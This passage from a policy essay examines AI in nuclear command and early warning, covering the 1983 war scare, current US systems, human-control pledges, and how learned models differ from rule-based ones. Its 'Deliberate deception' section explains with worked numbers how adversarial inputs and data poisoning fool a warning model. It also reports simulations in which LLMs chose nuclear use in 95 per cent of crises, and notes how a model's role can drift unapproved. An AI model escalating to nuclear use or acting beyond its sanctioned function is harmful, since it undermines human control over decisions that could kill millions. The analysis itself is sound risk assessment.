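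The KGB's own specialists saw this difficulty. In August 1984 a KGB general, Shapkin, discussed RYAN with the Stasi, East Germany's security service. The Stasi's foreign intelligence chief recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf 1984). Shapkin warned that a large number of Western measures could mislead observers, and he wanted the list to include only indispensable signs. The KGB also gave its officers abroad a general assignment instead of the full list, partly to avoid formulaic answers. Yet it asked them to cover RYAN in monthly reports and to report urgent news at once.

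A monthly reporting requirement gives an officer a reason to find something to report. Headquarters then receives more signs of danger, and leaders grow more worried and demand closer watching, which produces more reports. Miles notes that the Board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" of this kind. Americans may have added to it, because according to the FBI, agencies that controlled double agents had sometimes passed the Soviets material that could suggest American plans for a pre-emptive attack.

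Officers could have done all of this by writing and reading reports on paper. But a computer could conceal how weak the evidence was, because a leader who saw only a total would not know that it included a report of a full car park, and so could not ask whether there had been a party.

### Was the war scare real?

The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Board reported that the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. In *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, Jones and Hoffman cite American intelligence records of fighter-bombers in East Germany loaded with nuclear bombs and on 24-hour alert. The Board believed that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an attack, and it criticised American intelligence for dismissing that possibility so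 confidently in 1984.

Miles finds no sign in the available Soviet-bloc documents that leaders thought the exercise concealed an attack or considered striking first. He argues that RYAN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions had not yet been made, and the list of indicators was not final until 1986. Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB defector whose testimony first made the scare famous, later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, also concludes that RYAN probably did not play the central role others have given it.

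The sceptics have the better evidence about the computer's role. Wolf's note shows that in August 1984 the KGB had only just created a division for RYAN and was still planning the technology to evaluate incoming reports, so it is unlikely that a computer caused the alert in November 1983. The note does not necessarily contradict the Board's account of a model running since 1979. The Board may be describing a score of long-term strength, and Wolf a later system for detecting immediate preparations.

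The evidence about fear is more balanced. Commanders put aircraft on alert as a precaution, but this does not establish what the Politburo believed. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, so the lack of documentary evidence is not conclusive either. In an article on AI in nuclear command for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Johnson says that biased data in VRYAN drove a feedback loop that heightened the Kremlin's fear. That could have happened, but it is too uncertain to use as an established example of a computer bringing a country closer to war.

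### Objections to AI and objections to software

Little of Parnas's case depended on AI. A missile-defence program written by ordinary methods would still have lacked a trustworthy specification, a realistic test and any chance to fix faults during use. The Eastport Group's remedy also concerned the design of large systems in general. Borning's examples came from conventional warning computers, and his argument would apply to any program whose error could lead to a launch within minutes.

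Parnas had separate objections to AI, which he aimed at expert systems. He wrote that when people are asked how they solve a problem, the rules they give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers then add a new rule whenever the program can't handle a case, until its behaviour becomes hard to predict. He trusted such programs even less than badly organised conventional ones. He had read that the standard example of a successful expert system, which chose components for VAX computers, had become very difficult to maintain.

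The objections to VRYAN were mostly about its users' assumption that American superiority would lead to an attack, rather than about AI or the size of the program. A small program, or a clerk with a calculator, could have produced the same misleading score from that assumption.

Parnas's most specific objection to AI in missile defence was that developers build expert systems by interviewing human experts. He doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, so there would have been nobody to interview. A program that learned from examples could do without the interviews, but it would need recordings of the enemy's real warheads and decoys, which the enemy would try to keep secret.

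## What is AI used for in nuclear forces, and what is it barred from doing?

Armed forces now have machine-learning models that can do work the expert systems of the 1980s could not, and they want to use some of these models in nuclear forces. There is no public evidence that any state has let such a model decide whether to launch. Armed forces are starting to use the models for supporting tasks, but outsiders have to infer which tasks from speeches, contracts and company publicity.

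The table sorts the main American uses by status. "Fielded" means a command uses the system, and "funded" means the government is paying for the work. "Proposed" covers plans and recommendations, and "rumoured" means outsiders infer the use from indirect evidence.

| Use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Combining sensor data for air defence | Fielded |
| Defending nuclear command networks against hackers | Funded, with work under way |
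| Removing false missile tracks | Funded; in development in 2024 |
| Linking satellite, radar and intelligence data to find threats | Proposed |
| Predicting which parts will fail | Proposed; actual use in nuclear forces unclear |
| Predicting an adversary's next move | Funded for strategy in general; nuclear use rumoured |
| Continuously revising nuclear strike options | Rumoured |

### Warning

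The clearest example in service is Pathfinder, which NORAD and US Northern Command developed with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. General Glen VanHerck, who then led both commands, promoted it to Congress in 2021. Older systems handled each sensor's data separately and left much of it unused. Pathfinder pools the data and uses machine learning to pick out objects that no single sensor shows clearly. It mainly helps NORAD watch for aircraft and cruise missiles, as SAGE did, rather than ballistic missiles. But cruise missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and NORAD assesses both kinds of attack.

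Pooling readings from several sensors, or sensor fusion, can strengthen weak evidence of a missile. Suppose one faint echo in 100 comes from a missile and the rest come from birds or weather. A radar reading that is four times as likely for a missile as for anything else raises the chance of a missile to about 4 per cent. If an independent sensor gives an equally suggestive reading, the chance rises to about 14 per cent. An operator who saw either reading alone might ignore it.

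Fusion could also weaken the two-sensor rule, because an error in a program that interprets both the infrared and the radar data could affect both readings. Officers could still catch its mistakes if they kept a separate view of the raw data, as they did in November 1979.

Other projects are closer to missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit plans technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude.

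Suppose the sensors produce 1,000 false tracks for every real one, and such a filter removes 90 per cent of the false tracks and 1 per cent of the real ones. The chance that a remaining track is real rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. In a raid of 200 missiles, losing two tracks would hardly matter. However, the 1 per cent figure applies to missiles like those in the training data. The filter might remove every track of an unfamiliar type of missile, and officers would have nothing on the screen to question.

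Agahi also suggests that AI could recognise a faulty sensor from unusual readings, and notes that technical failures have caused false alarms before. The false alarm of June 1980 gives this idea little support, because the fault was in a message computer, not a sensor. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 supports it better, but a model would have needed examples of sunlight reflected from clouds, and the satellite system was new.

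Recognising a missile also does not establish what its launch means. Agahi argues that this takes an understanding of the political and military situation that AI may lack. In March 1980, sensors correctly detected a Soviet training launch, but the meaning of the launch still had to be interpreted.

### Network defence and maintenance

In June 2026, War on the Rocks (2026) asked Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, how far the technology had advanced. They gave cybersecurity for NC3 as an example of continuing progress. AI cybersecurity software typically learns a network's normal traffic, including which machines exchange messages and when, and flags departures from it.

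A mistaken flag wastes some time if the software only alerts a technician, but it might stop a genuine order if the software can block traffic by itself. That mistake would be more likely in a crisis, because commanders would send unusual messages at unusual hours and the software would have been trained mostly on peacetime traffic. Such a tool could therefore interfere with the requirement that a valid order always get through, even though nobody thinks of it as part of the launch chain.

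Predictive maintenance carries less risk. A model learns from the temperatures, vibrations or other readings of parts that later failed, then estimates which parts in service will fail next. A needless warning wastes a spare part. Inspectors should still find a missed fault at the next inspection, unless managers have used the model as a reason to inspect less often. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) presents planning and predictive maintenance as areas where AI could make nuclear forces safer and more efficient, provided that people keep making the critical decisions.

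### Decision support

Strategic Command's leaders have endorsed AI for command in general terms. According to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems*, General Cotton emphasised the advantages AI would bring to NC3 but wanted a human in the loop. He said this would "maximize the adoption of these capabilities and maintain our edge over our adversaries". He thus presented human involvement as a way to get more AI into service, as well as a limit on it.

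His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke at the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium. Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, reports that he listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside modernising NC3 and replacing missiles, bombers and submarines. These statements are good evidence of intent, but they do not establish that a model now drafts nuclear options. The forecast of such software by Saltini and colleagues is partly inference.

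Isabelle Williams goes further in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, writing that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. But the conflicts she cites, in Ukraine and Iran, are conventional. The use of AI there makes its use in nuclear forces more plausible, because armed forces tend to reuse tools their staff already know, but it is not direct evidence of it.

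### A back seat, or another way in?

Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They say the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it to support analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, also from June 2026, argues that AI is reaching the nuclear arsenal through "left of launch" operations. These use cyber attacks, sabotage or strikes on launchers to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. The article traces the phrase to a 2014 memorandum between the heads of the US Army and Navy. A 2019 US review of missile defence gave attacks on launchers a larger role, and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this looked like a first-strike capability.

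Much of the evidence concerns Rhombus Power, a company advised by the retired general Stanley McChrystal. Rhombus has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making, and it reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. The New Republic doubts that this rate would be good enough for starting a nuclear conflict.

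It is hard to judge whether the figure is good or bad without knowing how hard the predictions were. Suppose a country prepares a real missile attack on one day in 1,000. A program that always predicted "no attack" would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and would be useless. A program that was right 78 per cent of the time, both on days with preparations and on days without, would raise about 220 false alarms over those 1,000 days and have a 78 per cent chance of detecting the real attack. Only about one alarm in 280 would be genuine, so a commander who ordered a strike on each alarm would almost always be attacking a country that was not about to fire.

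The two articles could both be right, because they mostly describe different things. Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities for its own nuclear operations, while The New Republic covers intelligence and conventional attacks that could affect another country's nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp's judgement of how much AI is inside American nuclear command fits the rest of the evidence better. A general contract for strategic software does not prove that anyone uses the software to plan pre-emptive strikes. Rhombus officials also cite a case in which their analysis could have calmed a crisis, because it identified activity at Pakistani bases that India might have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

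Still, The New Republic has identified a risk that rules on launching would not cover. A country whose launchers are being tracked has reason to worry even if the system tracking them has no role in nuclear orders. If it has 100 mobile launchers and an enemy can find and destroy each with 90 per cent probability, about ten survive. At 99 per cent, one survives on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none does if the outcomes are independent. An attacker would be reckless to rely on that chance, but the defender might respond by building more missiles or by launching early in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* also describes these dangers.

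### Other nuclear-armed states

Public information on other countries is mostly pledges and general statements, though there are a few more clues about China. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman, a SIPRI researcher, who wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. The Irregular Warfare Center mentions Chinese use of AI in warship management, which might matter to nuclear forces but is not nuclear command.

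Russia has Perimeter, but no reliable public account shows that it contains a learned model. Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 paper promising human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. The paper does not describe the software they use.

India's delegate at the United Nations, Manish Tewari, acknowledged in October 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and said the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan's collective command arrangements are fairly well known, but there is hardly any public evidence about AI within them.

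### The words of the limits

The broadest American pledge is in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to begin or end nuclear use. The President's information comes from warning and analysis, so on a generous reading the word "informing" extends the pledge well beyond the launch order. But the pledge does not specify which actions are critical, or whether a person must check an assessment or merely pass it on.

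In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress set out a related policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This protects the steps after the President's decision better than those before it. A person would have to act before a missile could be launched, but an AI model could have written the briefing that informed the decision. The provision is also a statement of policy, worded with "should", and it attaches no penalty.

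In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, connects it to the familiar worry that leaders might let a machine choose whether or how to start a nuclear war. The affirmation would rule out an automatic launch, but it does not mention the assessments and options that a human would use to decide.

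In December 2025 the UN General Assembly addressed the subject in resolution 80/23. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, the resolution calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems and a prohibition on AI starting a strike by itself. That would go further than the Biden–Xi statement, since a command system includes warning and communications. The article reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and that these states objected to vague language that might restrict military development. The resolution's force is also weaker than "prohibition" suggests, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

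The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI in 2023. The first version contained a provision on human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November left it out. The Trump administration has not rescinded the declaration, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

### What changed in 2026

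The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It might have given the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states an occasion to accept a common rule. Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that the five have been discussing AI risks in private, without the states that have no nuclear weapons.

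Trump and Xi returned to the subject when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result on television the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said that AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence", should not be autonomous in major military actions.

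This is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations, perhaps including attacks on missile launchers. It is also weaker in one respect, because a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it, for example by reading out a target list that software has produced. Bessent's reported remarks did not mention nuclear weapons specifically. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording is broader still and less definite. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

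Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists the declaration's four subjects, which do not include AI. Around the time of the summit, the three countries were reportedly seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

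States without nuclear weapons asked for more at a conference in early December. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported that 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called there for full human control and warned about the risks of putting AI into nuclear command. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### Which functions the limits reach

The next table shows how the four main American and US–Chinese commitments apply to the jobs in a nuclear force. Entries are uncertain where a commitment's wording is unclear.

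| Function | US pledge, 2022 | US law, fiscal 2025 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and intelligence analysis | Covered if "critical to informing" the President | Not directly | Not covered | Unclear |
| Drafting options | Covered on the same condition | Not directly | Not covered | Unclear |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Assumes that the President decides | Covered | Covered as a major military action |
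| Sending and carrying out the order | Covered | Covered | Not expressly covered | A human must be involved |
| Network defence and maintenance | Generally not covered | Only if safeguards are at risk | Not covered | Not covered |

Deciding is the most firmly protected job in the table, and no government has publicly asked a machine to do it. Most of the funded and proposed uses fall in other rows. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) was early to argue that the main international efforts did not deal adequately with decision-support systems. Williams adds that human control may mean little if leaders depend on AI assessments or have no time to manage without them.

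The narrow limits are still useful because they rule out the kind of system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, and states can agree on them without revealing secret software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also singles out automated retaliatory launch as a use to avoid. A ban on all AI in warning systems would be harder to justify, since a good filter might prevent a false alarm.

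Several proposals would extend the limits to particular functions. In the US–Chinese expert dialogue that The Straits Times reported in September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning autonomous attacks of that kind and setting up a hotline for military incidents involving AI. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two governments could use the phrase for very different amounts of machine autonomy.

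Williams favours fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine nuclear systems for ways they might lead to accidental or unauthorized use. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on AI tools in nuclear operations and submit to independent audits. These reports could be useful without disclosing any code if they listed the functions in which a model is used and the checks on it. Auditors would mainly struggle to get access, as GAO did when it examined the Pentagon's command computers in the 1970s.

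## Is a learned model a different kind of machine from a programmed one?

People wrote the rules for nearly all the Cold War machines, but many of the programs that armed forces now want for warning, maintenance and analysis learn from examples. Some analysts call both kinds AI but still treat them differently. SIPRI counts rule-based warning software as AI, but lists separate dangers for recent models. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear systems for decades. They ask what would count as "novel" AI, and distinguish narrow tools built for one task from newer systems that can plan and carry out many tasks.

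The term "AI" causes part of the confusion. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that people tend to use it for whatever computers cannot yet do. A program that could win at chess counted as AI until one existed, and then people saw it as ordinary programming. A learned missile detector may likewise seem revolutionary until it enters service and routine afterwards, so it is better to compare how learned and programmed machines work.

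### The case for continuity and the case for a break

One argument for continuity is that AI will hardly change nuclear command. War on the Rocks (2022) judged a material impact unlikely because command systems had been automated for decades, though it expected AI to matter more in intelligence and early warning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) agrees, arguing that commanders gain little from software that is good at finding moving targets because nuclear weapons are meant for large targets, usually chosen in advance. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This argument may be right about the launch decision, but it is a forecast of where states will use AI and does little to show what kind of machine a learned model is.

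A stronger argument starts from Herbert Lin's point in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning is "still a way of programming computers". Training replaces handwritten instructions, but the resulting model runs on computers whose basic design has changed little since the 1940s. If a trained detector and a programmed one miss the same missiles and raise the same false alarms, the officer on duty has no reason to care how each was made. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) similarly think that machine learning amplifies existing security threats to nuclear systems instead of creating new categories of threat.

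Lin also gives a reason to consider a learned model a different kind of machine. A person can in principle trace a written program from input to output to learn what happened. An advanced learned model has a vast set of numbers in place of written rules, and people generally cannot translate those numbers into rules they understand.

In a public debate in January 2025, reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre argued that learned models differ in kind from earlier automation. His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, wanted AI to help recognise missiles and work out their flight paths, because every minute saved would give the President more time to decide. Scharre replied that nobody has data on nuclear war for a model to learn from. Self-driving cars have abundant data from real roads and still sometimes hit parked vehicles. He worried most that a model would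 perform well for years in peacetime and then fail in its first real crisis.

### Two missile detectors

Suppose a satellite takes an infrared picture every ten seconds, and two programs check the pictures for missiles. All the numbers here are invented. Detector A follows a written rule. It reports a launch if a spot is brighter than 5 units in three successive pictures and moves at a speed a climbing rocket could reach. Detector B is a neural network trained on 100,000 simulated launches and a million recorded scenes without a launch. It scores each set of three pictures between 0 and 1 and reports a launch if the score is above 0.9.

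A's engineers chose the brightness, the number of pictures and the range of speeds, and a colleague can dispute each choice. B's engineers made choices too, including the size of the network, the training examples and the 0.9, but training produced the condition that separates launches from other scenes. A reviewer can still check some of the assumptions behind B, such as how hot a plume should be and how fast a rocket should climb, because somebody wrote them into the simulator. But the reviewer can't read what the network learned from them.

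Now suppose sunlight on a cloud sets off both detectors. A's engineers replay the pictures and find that the cloud had a brightness of 7 and drifted at a permitted speed. They add a condition that makes A ignore any spot close to the sun's expected reflection. They can also tell that A will now miss a missile rising through that patch of sky while the glare lasts.

B's engineers replay the same pictures and get a score of 0.97. They can cover parts of each picture to find out which parts raise the score, but this doesn't explain why. To repair the network, they add scenes of sunlit cloud to the examples and train it again. This can change every weight, so the network may now misjudge a scene that it used to get right. If the old and new versions disagree on one in 1,000 of the million archived scenes, somebody has to examine 1,000 scenes. A simpler repair is to put A's new condition in front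 of B, which fixes this fault with a rule that people can read.

If an enemy builds a missile with a cooler engine, whose plume has a brightness of 4, A will miss it every time. But an analyst who hears about the engine can work this out from the rule before the missile flies, and ask for a lower threshold. B may do better, because the plume's shape and movement could outweigh its low brightness, or it may give the missile a score of 0.02. Its engineers would have to simulate the new missile and run the network to find out. B's score also doesn't have to fall when a scene is unlike anything in its training, so a burning pipeline might score 0.99.

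A written rule can therefore fail on a new kind of input at least as often as a learned one. The moon caused such a failure at Thule in 1960. The written rule's advantage is that people can work out how it will respond. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks as potential benefits of AI in early warning. B might provide both, but the written rule's mistakes are easier to predict and repair.

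### What a clean record proves

Testing could make up for B's lack of readable rules if the military could do enough of it. Let f be the chance of a false alarm on any one day. If the days are independent, the chance of n days without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest f that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

Borning's calculation of how long a warning system must run without a dangerous failure uses the same rule, with years in place of days.

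| False-alarm rate to rule out | Clean days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 300 | 0.8 |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 300,000 | 821 |

Showing that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days takes 82 years of testing without a false alarm. A single false alarm in that time would lengthen the test to about 130 years. The BMEWS radars, which began operating in 1960, have not run for even 82 years.

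The rule applies to both A and B. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever engineers change the program. If they update a detector every year, no version has more than 365 clean days, which rules out only rates above about one in 120. SIPRI notes that some learned models keep adjusting their parameters after deployment, so the model in use is no longer exactly the one that was tested. This problem is still hypothetical for nuclear forces. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there is no evidence that anyone has fielded a truly self-learning system.

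Scharre's worry about a crisis would remain even after 82 years without a false alarm. If one day in 1,000 is a crisis day, those 30,000 days include only 30 of them. The rule then gives a limit of 3/30 for the false-alarm rate in crises, so a detector with a perfect record could still raise a false alarm on one crisis day in ten.

Engineers could instead simulate 30,000 days in an afternoon, but the result would be reliable only if the simulated days resembled real ones. This problem is worse for B if its training examples came from the same simulator, because the test would then contain the same mistaken assumptions B had learned.

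Inspecting written rules can establish facts about a system that no number of days without errors can. Anyone who reads A's rule knows that a spot appearing in only two pictures will never trigger it, however bright the spot is. Testers can also use the rule to choose their tests. Since A treats every brightness above 5 alike, one test at 4.9 and another at 5.1 are more useful than hundreds at random. Nobody has a comparable list of B's boundaries. Mathematicians can prove some statements of this kind about small networks, but the proofs become much harder as networks grow.

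But inspection covers only the program. It would not have found the faulty chip that caused the false alarms of June 1980. Nor does it ensure that the specification is right, and as Parnas argued about missile defence, a program can do exactly what a wrong specification requires. Inspection also depends on people asking the right questions. The engineers at Thule could have asked what their program would do with an echo from the moon, but they dealt with such echoes only after the false alarm.

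### Learning about attacks that have never happened

Horowitz expects that any learned warning program would have to train on simulated data, because there is no large collection of nuclear attacks to use. There is more real data on missiles, since countries test them and launch space rockets, and satellites record the plumes. Developers can use these recordings to train a model to detect rockets, and can check its results against launches that they know took place. Lin calls such a check a "clear ground truth" and considers AI less risky where one exists, but there is no comparable record for identifying an attack.

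Simulated examples can also teach a model a mistake that is hard to notice. Suppose B's simulated launches all have slightly smoother backgrounds than the recorded scenes without launches. The network could separate the two groups perfectly by learning that a smooth background means a launch. It would pass every test on new simulated launches but miss most real ones. A few dozen recordings of real launches would reveal the mistake. No recordings of a real mass attack exist, so a similar mistake in detecting one could remain hidden.

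Programmers who wrote explicit rules had no attack data either, but they could often use physics instead. The BMEWS computer used the laws of motion to predict where a missile would land, and those laws apply to a thousand missiles as well as to one. A learned model may also work correctly on cases beyond its examples, but its designers have less reason to expect that it will. Engineers can reduce this difference by using a network only to recognise the missile's exhaust plume and written equations to calculate the missile's path.

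Physics does not help a model judge a state's intentions. SIPRI notes that nuclear-armed states often keep their red lines vague on purpose, which makes them hard for a decision-support model to interpret. People find them hard to interpret too, and no human adviser has seen a war in which two nuclear-armed states used nuclear weapons against each other. Scharre argues that people can still adapt to new situations, while AI systems cannot. He was speaking of systems in early 2025, and AI Frontiers acknowledges that capabilities have improved a great deal. The lack of real cases is a more lasting problem, because nobody could check even a much better model's advice against past cases.

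### Deliberate deception

An enemy may also use "adversarial examples", which Avin and Amadae describe as inputs made to cause a trained model to give a wrong answer. Suppose a very simple network multiplies the brightness of each of a picture's 10,000 points by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and sounds an alarm if the total exceeds 1. An ordinary picture scores 0. If an enemy raises the brightness by 0.02 at every point with a positive weight and lowers it by 0.02 at every point with a negative weight, the score rises to 2 and the alarm sounds.

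Random noise that raises or lowers each point by 0.02 will mostly cancel out. It typically changes the total by

0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.02

An attacker who knows the weights can change each point in whichever direction raises the score. The changes then add up:

0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2

The alarm sounds even though no point in the picture has changed more than it did under the random noise. Testers who add random noise to pictures would be very unlikely to find this weakness.

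Doing this to a satellite is much harder than doing it to a picture on a laptop. The attacker would need to control heat sources across a landscape or break into the satellite's data link, and a break-in could fool Detector A as well. Influencing the training examples is more practical. A country that knows its rivals record its missile tests could test with one engine setting and plan to fight with another. SIPRI also warns of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data directly.

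Deception is as old as air defence, and written rules don't prevent it. An enemy who learned A's threshold could try to keep a plume below 5. But A's engineers can list the conditions an enemy would have to defeat, then add a sensor or change a number, whereas B's engineers have no such list. In 2019 Avin and Amadae reported that several years of intensive research had produced no robust defence against adversarial examples. In 2025 Mishra and Reiner still described reliable resistance to attack as a difficult technical problem, and in June 2026 AI Frontiers called it "very challenging". According to SIPRI, strengthening a model against attack often makes it worse at detecting new threats, which is a serious drawback in a warning system.

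### One model, many sensors

The Pentagon plans to combine more of its data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2022 strategy for linking all the American armed forces, in which AI organises and analyses incoming information. Integrating NC3 is one of the strategy's five lines of effort. Pathfinder, the air-defence system NORAD already uses, can combine data from more than 300 sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner.

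A fault in the program that reads all the sensors would undermine the two-sensor rule, whether there were two sensors or 300. But this danger comes from the sensors sharing one program, and it would exist even if people had written that program.

Lin illustrates the danger with the false alarm of November 1979. He argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic simulation supplies everything the sensors would report. Whether he is right depends on where the system got its data. A model that received its data at the same point as the displays would probably have been fooled, and so would a written program. If the model were connected directly to the sensors, it would have had the evidence the officers used to reject the alarm.

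Learning does make it harder to separate the evidence from each sensor. A written rule might require the infrared program and the radar program each to report an attack, so an officer can check what either one found. A network trained on both kinds of data together produces a single score. It may be more accurate because a faint radar echo can change how it scores a faint spot in the infrared image, but for the same reason nobody can easily tell what the radar showed by itself. The military could keep two separate networks and give up some of that accuracy. They would still need different training data, because two networks trained on the same simulated attacks could make the same mistake.

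Shanahan, a lieutenant general, is concerned about longer chains of models. An intelligence model might mislabel a truck as a missile launcher, a second model might count launchers that have left their bases, and a third might estimate the risk of attack. The commander would then receive a higher risk estimate because of the original mistake. He accepts that some of the individual effects may differ little from those before AI. Clerks and rule-based programs have always passed on mistakes, and the WWMCCS computers sometimes gave quick answers from data half a day old. The difference would be how many models are connected and whether anyone has a complete list of them.

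### A machine without a fixed job

Detectors A and B can only report a launch, but an LLM can do many jobs that its owners never planned for. An intelligence officer might ask one to summarise forty reports about an enemy's submarines, then ask what their movements probably mean, and then what the United States should do. In the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, the model would have moved within a few minutes from analysing information to helping select a decision, without anyone redesigning it, buying anything or approving the new use.

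The older advisory programs could not advise on subjects their rules didn't cover. FRESH, the Pacific Fleet's expert system, worked from rules about ships. To make it advise on escalation, people would have had to write new rules, which others could have reviewed or rejected.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, recommends that the Pentagon use LLMs to understand how a conflict might escalate. The Arms Control Association warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading models made the decisions themselves in simulated nuclear crises. AI Frontiers reports that in a King's College London study, apparently the same one, LLMs turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations. These results show that general-purpose models can produce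 nuclear decisions when asked, but they do not predict what a government would do with a model's advice.

AI Frontiers replies that no political leader would consult an AI model about a nuclear strike or follow its advice against their own judgement. That may be true of presidents, but it is less convincing about the staff who write their briefings. CSIS's *Left of Launch* expects AI to enter nuclear work in places senior decision-makers may not immediately recognise, such as intelligence, simulation and maintenance. Shanahan thinks LLMs used outside nuclear command could influence assessments that later shape a nuclear decision, and wants analysts to disclose whenever they use LLMs in such work.

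Generality also makes the 3/n rule harder to use. If reviewers check 3,000 of a model's summaries and find no serious error, they can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 summaries of the same kind will contain one. They cannot infer anything from this about the model's advice on escalation, and they may not even agree on what would count as an error in that advice.

A staff officer can also move from summarising reports to giving advice, and commands manage this with ranks, job descriptions and rules about who briefs whom. They could restrict a model too, for instance with an interface that accepts only documents and returns only summaries. But summarising already requires choosing what matters, and an officer may have a less restricted model on another computer. Shanahan expects enforcing prohibitions to be far harder than assigning tasks when it comes to AI agents, which can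 take a series of actions without asking a person each time.

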